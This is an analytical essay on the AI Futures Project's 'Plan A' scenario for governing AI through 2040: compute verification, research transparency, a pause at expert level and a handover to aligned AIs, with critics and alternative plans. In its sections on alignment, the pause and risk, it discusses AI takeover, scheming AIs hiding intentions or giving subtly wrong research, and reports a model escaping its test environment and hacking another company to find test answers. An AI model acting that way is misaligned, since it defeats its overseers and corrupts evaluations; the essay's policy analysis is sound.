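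*What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best published blueprint, but considers conduct, not technology, its weakest part. The distinction matters more once training resumes, because a tap can show that a datacenter ran only approved models but not that the officials who approved them judged well.

### Four principles for the restart

By the end of 2029, most countries have joined the agreement, and its members call themselves the Consortium. Each country regulates its own companies and lets the others check its compliance, so there is no world regulator. Alexander describes the smaller members as observers with less than a real vote. In return for following the rules, they get datacenters on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. The scenario allots 35% of compute and robots to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else.

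In 2030 the Consortium lets research resume under four principles. The most basic is to buy time. Members slow down whenever necessary to be confident of safety, and they forbid an intelligence explosion. Companies must present a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, before they go further. But nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI is trustworthy, so the Consortium can't write all its rules in advance.

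Under Plan A's total research transparency, companies publish almost everything about their research, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while customers' use of AI stays private. Governments and rival companies can then see what everyone is doing and negotiate over the parts they dislike. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way the Consortium decides on regulation. Transparency also makes it hard for a chief executive to train a secret loyalty into a model, because outsiders can see how the model was trained. Kokotajlo compares it to the ingredient label on food.

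Despite its name, the transparency isn't total, because companies don't publish the weights of their best models. The authors advise against that, as hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and a covert project could use a strong enough model to start its own intelligence explosion. On the authors' default timeline, AI takes only two months to go from top-expert level to superintelligence.

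Diffusing AI broadly means letting dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no chief executive or president has sole control of the most capable AIs. Kokotajlo thinks this will happen if the leaders have to slow down and publish their methods. Doing it safely requires both policies, because a speed limit alone would let the leaders keep their advantage, while publishing alone would help everyone race.

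The agreement's failure would also be more dangerous in a world with more companies at the frontier and far more chips. Kokotajlo warns that a resumed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as the one the deal interrupted. Plan A addresses this risk through the principle of reversibility. The Consortium steers companies towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a datacenter but can't make people forget an algorithm. It also adopts mutually assured compute destruction, under which the datacenters built since the agreement began would be destroyed if it collapsed.

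These principles conflict. Nobody can take back an algorithm once a company publishes it, and relying on hardware means building a great deal of it. In Plan A, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, more than 200 times the total implied by the declaration thresholds a few years earlier. According to hardlyworking1's summary of his reasoning, Larsen accepts that building on this scale is wise only if scaling quickly has large benefits and datacenters can be reliably verified and destroyed. A failure of verification would therefore let a cheat through and also remove much of the reason for building the datacenters.

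Publication also reduces the reward for finding better algorithms, since a company can't keep them to itself. hardlyworking1 agrees that this is partly intended, but worries that the plan does too little to encourage safety research, on which everything else depends.

### Why neither faster nor slower

The main argument against going faster is that alignment takes time. Because a scheming AI would hide its intentions, developers can't rely on testing a product, watching it fail and fixing it. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo also says he expects several changes in how companies build AI before superintelligence, and some of them may force researchers to stop and repeat training runs. Safety measures also take extra resources, as seat belts and airbags do, including months of development time. He thinks three months is absurdly short for alignment and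 isn't sure that a decade would be enough.

The main argument against going slower is that agreements break down. Alexander cites START and New START, the treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons. They held for a few decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and they expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A needs its deal to last about eleven years, which falls between the two examples, so they support hurrying but give little indication of how much.

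Alexander gives other reasons for not waiting. A government that had hidden some of its chips could eventually gain a decisive advantage from them, although the authors calculate that this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving. If a university's computers could one day train a dangerous AI, inspectors would have too many places to look, and governments could prevent this only by policing ordinary computing or slowing the whole economy. Delay also prolongs the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might help prevent. He thinks this last reason alone would allow a somewhat longer wait, of decades but not centuries.

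Together, these arguments support a delay of several years to a few decades, but they don't single out 2040. They also explain why the Consortium raises its limit on AI capabilities through the early 2030s instead of leaving training switched off. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Even if AI stopped at its present level, he expects the world would spend the next twenty years absorbing a change on the scale of the internet.

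### The economy of the 2030s

Economic growth accelerates as the permitted level of AI rises. In the current version of the site, the economy grows by 50% in 2032, compared with a usual American rate of around 3%. AIs and robots do about 20% of all labour that year, weighted by its economic value, and about 85% in 2035. Timewell reports that the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, but the notes to Kokotajlo's July interview give a much lower figure of 8%.

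People who lose their jobs live on a citizen's dividend, which the government funds by charging for permits to build compute and robots. In 2025 dollars, the payment to each American adult rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, and by 2040 nobody has an income below $10 million. Alexander's post gives older figures of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. People outside the United States receive an average of $9,000 in 2035.

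The dollar amounts are hard to interpret because automation makes manufactured goods and mental work very cheap, while land, which is in fixed supply, becomes more expensive. The payments would also be unaffordable without the economic boom, since giving $1 million to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $270 trillion, some nine times the country's output in 2025.

The Consortium limits even this growth to one doubling a year, because uneven growth could start another race. Alexander gives the example of America growing by 150% a year while China grows by 100%. The ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would rise by 25% each year and about ninefold over ten years. The members therefore cap compute and robots and confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all of them can monitor.

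James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seriously doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in a single year. According to Timewell, he notes that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich economy, and he questions whether people would tolerate the 12% employment rate he was discussing. Anthropic expects a lot from AI, and the extreme scenario in its *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has output 32% higher by 2030. That is far beyond most published estimates, and some of the best known add only about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Plan A has more growth in one year than Anthropic's extreme scenario has by 2030, although it comes later, when robots have started to multiply.

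Plan A vouches only for the broad picture. Most of its recommendation would still hold if Pethokoukis is right, because neither a misaligned takeover nor concentration of power requires 50% growth. An AI could become capable of deceiving its developers and designing its own successor long before factories had adapted to it.

Slower growth would do more damage to the plan's politics. The dividend compensates people for losing their jobs, and shared wealth gives governments a reason to keep the agreement, so a smaller boom would leave less to offer both. The danger remains if growth is slow because businesses take years to adopt very capable AI, but there is little to slow down if AI itself has turned out to be weak. Alexander says that if AI is heading only for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan hardly matters.

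### The pause at expert level

In 2035, AI reaches top-expert level and the Consortium stops raising the limit. Until researchers know how to align such systems, safety depends mainly on containing and monitoring them. Plan A doesn't expect this to work on a superintelligence, so it has the Consortium stop before reaching one.

The Consortium wants these AIs to do alignment research, but it can't assume they will cooperate. An AI that produced convincing but subtly wrong research would be worse than one that refused. Human researchers therefore start with interpretability (methods of working out what is happening inside a neural network), better training data and redesigned training. At this stage they aim to build an expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative, even if nobody can guarantee that it would behave well in every situation.

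The Consortium then sets vast numbers of these AIs to work on the rest of the problem. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed, which would amount to 100 billion researcher-years of thought each calendar year. He finds it plausible that they could solve alignment in a few years, but doubts that human researchers could do it in ten. The comparison slightly overstates the AIs' advantage, because experiments take time and people would have to check the important results at human speed.

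In the best case, Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten, the AIs replace today's trained networks with a more mathematical kind of AI. Researchers could then prove that it was aligned, or at least corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it or switch it off. People would also have to decide what the new AIs should value. They might obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. Alexander expects each country to choose, or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. He expects the AIs to bargain over any conflicts.

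If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, Plan A lets the pause continue until it is solved. That is the right rule if the alternative is to build a superintelligence nobody can trust, but it fits poorly with the plan's argument that the agreement won't last, because the agreement has to hold for as long as the research takes.

### Whether the pause could hold

Some critics don't believe the pause could last even five years. With millions of AIs at work, each as able as the best human scientists, they expect superintelligence to follow within a few years whatever the rules are. Plan A questions who would build it, since legal AI research would be public and regulated. An illegal project would have far fewer chips, and it couldn't quietly use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because inspectors monitor how people use them. The critics answer that they are worried about the AIs themselves,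 and think people would lose control of so many brilliant minds however much regulation and transparency there was.

Plan A is right that superintelligence wouldn't emerge on its own. A model does not become much more intelligent just because a datacenter keeps running it. Someone has to design and train a successor, and that takes chips that the Consortium is watching. But this is more reassuring about humans cheating than about AIs. If two months of unrestricted research would take expert-level AI to superintelligence, then during the pause, AIs of the same ability would have to spend five years studying how minds like theirs work without taking that step. Alignment research on that scale would presumably also reveal how to build more capable systems. Somebody would have to recognise dangerous work when an expert AI presented it as safety research. According to hardlyworking1, Plan A's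 main concern is a similar failure, in which a harmful AI design gets past all the safeguards.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario raised another technical problem. The commenter argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controls on giant datacenters would then achieve little. The commenter would make it a serious crime to share advanced AI knowledge with anyone who isn't a researcher with a security clearance. The project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety cases, though it was open to a stricter version if the political will appeared. Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't remove the danger, because if only Washington and Beijing knew of such an algorithm,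 each could run it without the other's knowledge.

This matters more if a method that needs little compute is likely to appear soon. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would make a sudden breakthrough on small machines unlikely. But Alexander also treats the arrival of dangerous AI on academic hardware as a reason to finish within a few decades, so the plan's supporters and this critic disagree more about when controls on datacenters will stop working than about whether they will.

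### The handover

By 2040, in the story, researchers are sure that the best AIs are aligned, and the AIs' values are public. Governments then begin to give them power. Alexander divides government into a sovereignty layer, which the AIs take over, and a policy layer, which people keep. An American president or a Chinese leader would still make the day-to-day decisions, but an aligned AI would control the missiles and refuse to go along with a coup or a nuclear strike ordered for no reason. The argument for this is that once AIs are trustworthy, the remaining dangers come from people who might break the agreement or start a war.

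Building superintelligence is a separate decision that needs stronger evidence. An AI trustworthy enough to guard nuclear weapons may not know how to build a far more intelligent AI and keep it aligned. In the scenario, regulators loosen the limits gradually and the AIs scale up carefully.

People soon hand over so many institutions and so much equipment that they could no longer shut the AIs down if they wanted to. Researchers who find a mistake in their alignment work during the pause can keep the limit in place and try again, but after the handover they can correct it only if the AIs let them.

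## What "the least bad plan we currently know of" claims

The phrase is the subtitle of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement, and each part of it limits the claim. "Least bad" only ranks the plan against its alternatives, so the plan could still be terrible. "Plan" restricts the comparison to courses of action that somebody has worked out. "We currently know of" makes the ranking provisional, since somebody may propose a better plan.

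The subtitle therefore doesn't mean that Plan A is good, safe, likely or the best plan possible. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that he and his colleagues haven't thought of every plan, and he asks other researchers to find one with fewer ways to go wrong. The authors took political feasibility into account by considering measures they could imagine governments adopting, but they then chose the ones they thought best over the ones they thought most likely. A better plan that no government would ever adopt wouldn't count against the subtitle.

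The word "plan" also excludes the option some critics prefer, which is to have no plan. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks people should muddle through, according to thezvi. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He expects any success to come from people working things out as they go, but he thinks their chances depend heavily on how many possibilities they have thought through beforehand. If Krier is right, adopting Plan A could be a mistake even if it is the least bad plan.

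Plan A's status as a plan is also debatable. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses its advice, describes the scenario as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". But it is unusually complete for its field. A contributor from Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, worked on the scenario for many months. He later commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement that it isn't the best plan he has seen, but it is the best that anyone has written up in such detail. The project told another commenter that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

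Taken literally, the subtitle ranks Plan A above every other plan the authors know of. Their remarks support a weaker claim, that it is the least bad plan anyone has written out in detail and that one or two sketchier plans may be as good. Greenblatt, one of the six authors, comes close to saying this in a comment that thezvi quotes, where he calls Plan A a good plan, "or at least the best plan anyone's written up". The weaker claim is fairly easy to defend because Plan A has so little competition. Eli Tyre, another supporter, says Plan A is his best guess mainly because so few serious contenders engage with the details.

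### The risk that remains

The authors think Plan A could easily end in disaster even if governments carry it out. People cite several numbers, which measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 70–81% | The authors' individual chances, as reported, of avoiding a misaligned takeover under Plan A |
| About 15% | Kokotajlo's figure for total catastrophe under Plan A |
| More than 50% | Kokotajlo's chance that AIs turn on people under current racing conditions |
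| 5–20% | The authors' chances, as Kokotajlo recalls them, that governments adopt Plan A or something like it |

The takeover estimates imply a 19% to 30% chance that AIs seize control despite the plan. Kokotajlo's 15% estimate for total catastrophe is lower, though it should be at least as high if every takeover counts as a total catastrophe. He may not count them all, since AIs that took control might leave people alive and fairly well off. He was also recalling a figure in conversation ("something like 15%") and added that different people have different answers. It seems safest to treat the remaining risk as somewhere between 15% and 30%, though it could be higher because the takeover estimates don't cover dictatorship or nuclear war. The plan's FAQ reportedly concedes that significant existential risk remains.

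Kokotajlo compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills 17% of the time, so the comparison is nearly exact. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their summary of the interview, add that every alternative is worse. Kokotajlo himself was more open, saying next that if people can do something even more cautious, they should.

He thinks Plan A would most likely fail because regulators did their job badly and approved a dangerous AI. He worries most about the first years of the deal, before regulators have built skill and outside scientists have had time to study what the companies publish. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, expect this failure. As Kokotajlo describes their view, people will approve AIs that only seem aligned before they get the honest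 expert-level AIs that the rest of the plan relies on. Nate Soares of MIRI calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that the plan would work as written.

The authors have also tested the plan in tabletop exercises. In about ten of roughly 100 games, the players started from an informal agreement between the US and China to try something like Plan A. These games went much better on average than the others, but about three of them ended badly. In roughly two, the players capped compute but left out one of the plan's main principles, requiring companies to publish their research. Few people could work with advanced AIs, so alignment research made little progress, and AIs took over after a new administration lifted the restrictions. In another, researchers solved alignment and the AIs did what people wanted, but the American president became a dictator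 and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Three failures in ten is close to the authors' estimates, but ten games played by people who mostly know the authors' arguments are weak evidence for any percentage. They are better evidence of how the plan might fail.

None of these figures is a forecast for the world as a whole. Kokotajlo says people would probably solve the alignment problem in time if they did Plan A really well. But all things considered, he thinks they won't, because he doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan.

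### "Actually good" or the lesser evil

In the introduction to AI 2040, the AI Futures Project says it wants to advocate something "actually good", not just a lesser evil. Yet it recommends Plan A as the least bad plan, which sounds very much like a lesser evil.

The two phrases partly describe different things. "Least bad" fits the decision to attempt Plan A, knowing how many ways it can fail, and "actually good" fits the world the plan would produce if it worked. Alexander also uses "actually good" in Astral Codex Ten, arguing that powerful AI would create enough wealth to satisfy people who now seem to want opposite things. Those who want faster growth would get far more than they are asking for, and someone who hopes for a cure for cancer by 2050 might have one by 2035.

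The authors also consider more options than the company heads they criticise. A chief executive who considers himself the lesser evil assumes the race will continue and asks who should win it. The authors look for ways governments could stop the race, which they argue becomes possible if enough people call for it.

This still leaves some tension with the introduction, which objects to the companies' strategy because it has a "scarily high chance" of leading to extinction or dictatorship. The authors' own estimate for Plan A, 15% to 30%, is also scarily high by any ordinary standard. If a chief executive sincerely put his own chance of causing a disaster at 20%, the authors couldn't object to the number, since it is about the same as theirs. They would have to show that he had underestimated the danger or that Plan A was safer, and either way they would be arguing about which option is less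 bad. The subtitle therefore describes their position more accurately than the introduction's objection does.

Alexander remembers Kokotajlo arguing that Plan A can serve as a floor for judging other proposals. That fits the subtitle well, because any new proposal has to beat the best plan so far. It is also a weaker claim than the subtitle, because a floor remains useful even if the Lightcone contributor is right that better plans exist but nobody has written them up yet.

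### The argument in four premises

The case for Plan A depends on four claims:

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive soon.
2. The default course, a race with few restraints, is intolerable.
3. The other known ways of avoiding that course do worse than Plan A.
4. Plan A's own costs are worth paying.

Many of the plan's critics reject only one of these, and what they should conclude depends on which.

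### Is superintelligence near?

The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to build AI that is smarter than people, probably within one to ten years. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo bases one argument for this on revenue. AI that could do nearly all the work in the economy might earn about $40 trillion a year. Its makers would be earning much less when they first built it, perhaps $1 trillion or $4 trillion, because they would still need to build enough chips and cautious customers would be slow to buy. OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled every year for a decade. If it kept tripling from about $20 billion in 2025, it would pass $1 trillion in 2029 and $4 trillion in 2030. This projection is not evidence that the growth will continue, and Kokotajlo himself expects Anthropic's even faster growth to slow.

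He also points to the poor record of people who said AI was about to stall. They named barriers such as common sense, causal reasoning and working without supervision, and AI got past each one within a few years. He thinks the best remaining candidate for such a barrier is that AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn a new task. He considers this less important for AI research than for most work, because companies can record thousands of researchers, run hundreds of thousands of AI agents and measure which experiments produce better models.

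Some people find the whole idea implausible. thezvi quotes the security researcher Joshua Saxe, who wonders why nobody has learned from the failed predictions that AI would replace radiologists. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's objection is more about how powerful superintelligence would be than about when it would arrive. He says that people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't can hardly believe the other side is serious.

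A commenter on thezvi's post, who works on putting AI into businesses, expands on this view. Legal liability, purchasing rules, unwritten knowledge and office politics all make it hard for a company to change, even with a capable model, and more intelligence may not remove these obstacles. New firms built around AI could displace the old ones, but markets and regulators usually take decades to complete such a change.

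These obstacles are a good reason to doubt the scenario's economic boom. They are less of an obstacle to the start of an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for customers such as hospitals to approve a purchase. AIs also don't need to be omnipotent for people to lose control. thezvi describes how this could happen without any AI deceiving anyone or using violence. People turn more and more decisions over to AIs because anyone who refuses falls behind competitors, until the AIs' goals and bargains determine what happens. Somebody who shares Lee's intuition could accept that story, though it would probably unfold more slowly than the authors expect.

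Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would side with Plan A's detractors if he were sure that AI was a normal technology. If he were sure that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, he would be closer to Plan A, which he would call naive, but he would call every other option "naive squared". Because he doesn't know which is true, he favours work that is useful in both cases, such as secure software, defences against pandemics and reliable supplies of food. thezvi agrees that all of this is worth doing, but doesn't think it would be nearly enough if superintelligence came.

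A reader who is confident that superintelligence is far off should oppose Plan A, and thezvi says as much, calling it a very large mistake to adopt the plan if superintelligence isn't coming before 2050. Alexander is too relaxed when he remarks that none of this matters if AI progress turns out to be modest. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten objected that in that case, slowing AI down would delay useful inventions and make the world worse for no reason. Another replied that AI could still concentrate power or push people aside through ordinary competition, which is a reason for some regulation but a weak one for Plan A.

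Buterin's uncertainty is harder to deal with. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A cuts the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 15% if superintelligence is near, and does no good otherwise. Someone who puts the chance that it is near at 20% would expect the plan to reduce the overall risk by 0.2 × 35, or 7 percentage points. They would also expect an 80% chance that the plan imposes years of needless controls. People can reasonably disagree about this trade, and thezvi doesn't think the answer is obvious. But a sceptic who dismisses the plan on these grounds must either be very confident that superintelligence is not near or doubt that the plan would reduce the risk by anything close to that much.

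Buterin suggests a way for the two camps to agree without settling the question. They could name events in advance, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and promise to become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Both sides would accept, since worriers expect these events and sceptics don't. thezvi likes the idea but asks who would make the promise and why anyone would keep it, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines in AI. Unemployment may also be a poor trigger. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. If so, mass unemployment could arrive after the intelligence explosion had begun, and it would be better to use a measured speed-up in AI research.

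### Is the default course intolerable?

Besides misaligned takeover and concentration of power, Kokotajlo now lists three more dangers in the default course: a world war, the loss of nearly all jobs, and terrorists or criminals using AI, especially to make biological weapons. The war could start because one country was about to gain a decisive advantage over all others. He imagines a nuclear power whose jobs are going to American companies and whose leader fears that AI will make the country's missiles useless any month now.

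The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks the default course is going fairly well. He argues that companies have a commercial reason to solve alignment, because customers want AI that does what they ask, and that safety has improved along with capability. He asks what researchers could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if they had paused in 2023. Larsen replied that this misreads the plan, which recommends advancing AI quickly to the level of top human experts and pausing only then, when researchers would have very capable systems to study.

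The reply answers the point about 2023 but not the commercial argument, which works for failures that customers can see. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its closed test environment, exploited unknown software flaws and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to its test. OpenAI has strong reasons to prevent a repeat. But companies can't respond to a failure they haven't noticed, and an AI that understood its situation might behave well until it no longer had to. The incident is good evidence that companies can lose control of their models, but only indirect evidence of the hidden scheming that worries Kokotajlo most.

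Kokotajlo argues that even people who dismiss the danger of misaligned AI, because they expect AIs to obey perfectly, should want Plan A if they fear dictatorship or war. He would make the same argument to someone who hoped to become the dictator, since that person couldn't be sure of winning the struggle for power. To reject the plan's premise completely, a reader must also believe that obedient superintelligence controlled by very few people would turn out well.

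A reader can agree with the authors that superintelligence is near and that the race is intolerable, but think another plan would do better. The authors invite this disagreement in their subtitle. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who praised the scenario but called it far from perfect, would love to see critics set out a stronger vision, though he suspects they will find it hard.

### Are the costs worth paying?

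Under Plan A, governments decide how much compute companies may use, send inspectors into datacenters and compel companies to publish their research. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, concluded that these restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the authors mean to prevent authoritarianism, but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and notes that the twentieth century had many well-meant authoritarian projects.

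Krier thinks people's reactions to plans like this depend mainly on whether they most fear AIs taking over, companies taking over or governments abusing new powers. thezvi thinks it matters much more whether they expect superintelligence, and he observes that those who call compute controls authoritarian mostly don't expect it. Naam fits this pattern. He calls the threat made up and thinks diminishing returns make runaway software improvement improbable. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and AIs with plausibly antisocial aims. METR's November estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research is some evidence of the first, and the Hugging Face hack is some evidence of the second. The evidence for the third is much weaker, because the model in the hack was trying to pass a test.

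thezvi also objects to Naam's standard of comparison. Naam seems to weigh Plan A against a future in which AI advances at full speed, governments stay out of the way and nothing goes badly wrong. If the authors are right about the default, nobody can choose that future. He adds that free countries already collect detailed records of everyone's income, decide who may practise medicine and, during the pandemic, told people to stay at home, without becoming dictatorships. This is a fair answer to the claim that any control over compute leads to tyranny. It is less reassuring about Plan A in particular, whose controls would last for at least a decade while AI was replacing many of the people whose cooperation a government now needs.

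Kokotajlo answers the objection by arguing that the plan spreads power out. It frustrates him that people who haven't read the scenario keep saying it would create a world regulator. Without an intelligence explosion, a company or country that is six months ahead stays only six months ahead and can't use its lead to control everybody else. Publication would expose secret loyalties trained into AIs, whether by a president or a chief executive. Buterin makes a related point about mutually assured compute destruction, which would let any of a handful of powers shut down advanced computing for everyone, including themselves. He considers that much less dangerous than letting a power cut off chosen enemies while exempting itself, and thinks people pay too little attention to the difference.

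Kokotajlo tells the interviewer he doesn't think publication would be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. He would add payments that give citizens some economic power, honest AI advisers that help voters notice when they are losing influence, and a ban on AIs trained to be extremely persuasive. Some of the plan's other safeguards could also help a would-be dictator. In the scenario, companies invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to answer questions under them. Kokotajlo admits that rulers could instead use them to find and purge potential whistleblowers. He would still allow them, because a ban might leave the only working lie detectors in a secret government project.

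Kokotajlo also hopes to replace some surveillance with AI auditors. An auditor would search a person's data for the answer to one permitted question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, report the answer and delete itself. His interviewer worries that a would-be dictator could get around the restriction. Kokotajlo replies that governments already collect the data and that limits on its use are better than none. He considers the argument that such limits would encourage governments to collect more data weak. It seems stronger than he allows, because a tool that makes surveillance less objectionable also makes it easier to expand. The auditors would also protect people only while the government agreed to use them.

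The underlying fear is a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictators died, but a ruler's loyal AIs could keep enforcing his wishes after his death. Plan A hands weapons to aligned AIs, which would refuse to take part in a coup, only around 2040. That leaves the decade before exposed to a coup, when governments have new powers over AI and millions of workers have lost the ability to strike.

The race would expose people to the same danger, however, and probably sooner. Governments intervene when they feel threatened by AI. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from vehemently opposing a licensing system to ordering Anthropic to stop deploying a model, because officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. Governments may well take control of AI whatever critics of Plan A prefer, and they might do it secretly and in a hurry. thezvi argues that if people refuse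 to design good tools for a crisis because they fear somebody will abuse them, governments will use worse ones.

The plan also has commercial and strategic drawbacks. *Total research transparency would be nice*, whose author works at METR, says it would force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and ask the United States to surrender much of its lead over China. Kokotajlo answers that America would lose its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. The METR author expects governments will have to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors also thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo doesn't trust auditors that far, since companies or governments might corrupt them, but says he would be very happy to get several independent ones with the power to check what companies tell them.

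A reader who thinks the plan's drawbacks are too great can therefore ask for a milder version before rejecting it. Weaker publication rules would burden companies less but make it harder to catch a president or chief executive who was training AIs to serve him. Someone whose main fear is state power might prefer a full shutdown, which Kokotajlo concedes may be even better at preventing concentration of power, but a shutdown would still need governments strong enough to enforce it. Anyone who accepts that superintelligence is near but trusts neither governments nor companies to control it would have to explain who should. thezvi thinks the AIs will end up in charge if nobody controls them.

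## Plans B, C and D: the alternatives ranked below Plan A

In AI 2040, Plans A, B, C, D and S are five options for a single decision that an American president faces in 2029. Plans B, C, D and S are therefore alternatives that a government might choose instead of Plan A, rather than fallbacks for when it can't get Plan A or the agreement has collapsed.

A plan can be both an alternative to Plan A and a fallback if Plan A fails. Plan C, in which the leading company uses its lead to work on safety, is the clearest example. Plan B, sabotage, could follow a failed negotiation, but it would be a poor replacement for an agreement that broke down after several years. Plan D, the race, is mainly what happens if nobody chooses a plan. The AI Futures Project partly acknowledges this when it introduces the four plans as the main ways America could respond "(or not)".

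The letters very likely come from Greenblatt, one of the scenario's authors. Nine months before the launch, his *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorted responses to misalignment by how much political will they require. His Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works with a little compute, and Plan E involves almost no effort. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

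AI 2040 has nearly the same ranking of plans. In its launch announcement, the AI Futures Project explains the name differently, saying that Plan A is a recommendation and not a prediction. That explains the letter A, but it hardly explains why the other plans are called B, C and D.

Greenblatt's ranking is closer to the everyday meaning of "Plan B" as a fallback. Safety researchers can't choose how much political will there is and have to prepare for whatever amount exists, so Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D. AI 2040 addresses a government that can choose, so it treats the plans as options. Its Plan B is also more violent, since it means a lead won by sabotage, while in 2025 Plan B meant a lead that the American government had secured.

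### Plan B: sabotage China

In the Plan B branch, which Timewell summarises from the PDF edition, the president announces an American-led coalition. Countries that join and follow the rules get access to the best AI, and those that refuse "will become our adversaries". The government merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the big American companies into one project under the president's ultimate control. Other governments ask how they can check that America is keeping its own rules, but they get no satisfying answer because Washington won't let foreign inspectors into its datacenters. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has two bad options, handing over to the AIs or escalating towards war. The story treats neither country as a villain, since each escalates out of fear that the other will get there first.

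The plan is attractive because attacking chips could gain a lot of time. Larsen estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion take about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If strikes destroyed nine-tenths of the compute that China uses for AI research, an explosion that would have taken China one year would take about six. America could then slow down as well and use the extra time to work on safety. The authors expect a version of the plan that relies on hacking and supply-chain interference to gain less time than an armed version.

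The authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B. If executed well, it might allow a longer slowdown than Plan C, but they still consider it "significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S" because the risk of war is so high. They also fear that politicians would adopt the sabotage and drop the slowdown, which would bring every drawback of the race, plus a more powerful president and an earlier confrontation. This fear seems well founded. People who support sabotage because they fear losing to China have little reason to support slowing down once America is safely ahead, and under Plan B nobody outside the merged project could make it slow down.

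The armed version already has sympathisers outside fiction. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a report by an Obama-era national security adviser. The report calls on the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development, and presents strikes on Chinese datacenters as a possible way to keep China from reaching AGI. AI 2040 expects armed forces to draw up such options under every plan, including Plan A, so preparation alone does not amount to Plan B. But the report's stated purpose is to stop China, which is the half of Plan B that AI 2040 warns could survive without the other.

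Plan B also combines a national project with sabotage, though a government could pursue either without the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, sorts the possible responses into four groups and puts an American national project in one and threats of sabotage in another. A country can threaten to sabotage any reckless project without merging its own companies, and if the threat works, it never has to carry it out. China could make the same threat against America, so both would have a reason to hold back. That standoff would have its own dangers, but *AI 2040*'s negative assessment of Plan B is not much evidence about the standoff.

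If Beijing turned down the offer of Plan A, a president could still resort to sabotage under Plan B. Moving from Plan B to Plan A would be much harder, because China is unlikely to welcome American inspectors just after America has attacked its datacenters. Sabotage would also be of little use after several years of Plan A. By then companies would have published their methods and dozens of them would have caught up, so America would no longer have the lead that Plan B is designed to extend.

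### Plan C: spend the lead

Plan C begins with the president promising strong regulation and spending a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push hard for a deal that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let countries like them run their own advanced projects. The talks fail because China insists on verifying compliance for itself and the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors in.

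AI 2040's version of Plan C is therefore a fallback for an American government that has tried and failed to get something like Plan A. The talks fail on the problem that Plan A's early crash programme on verification is supposed to fix.

The leading American company reluctantly pauses when AI research is about to become fully automated. Its competitors catch up, and China narrows the gap. The companies tell the president that they could devote a fifth of their compute to safety and still move comfortably faster than China. AIs resume building better AIs, and the story then follows the slowdown ending of AI 2027.

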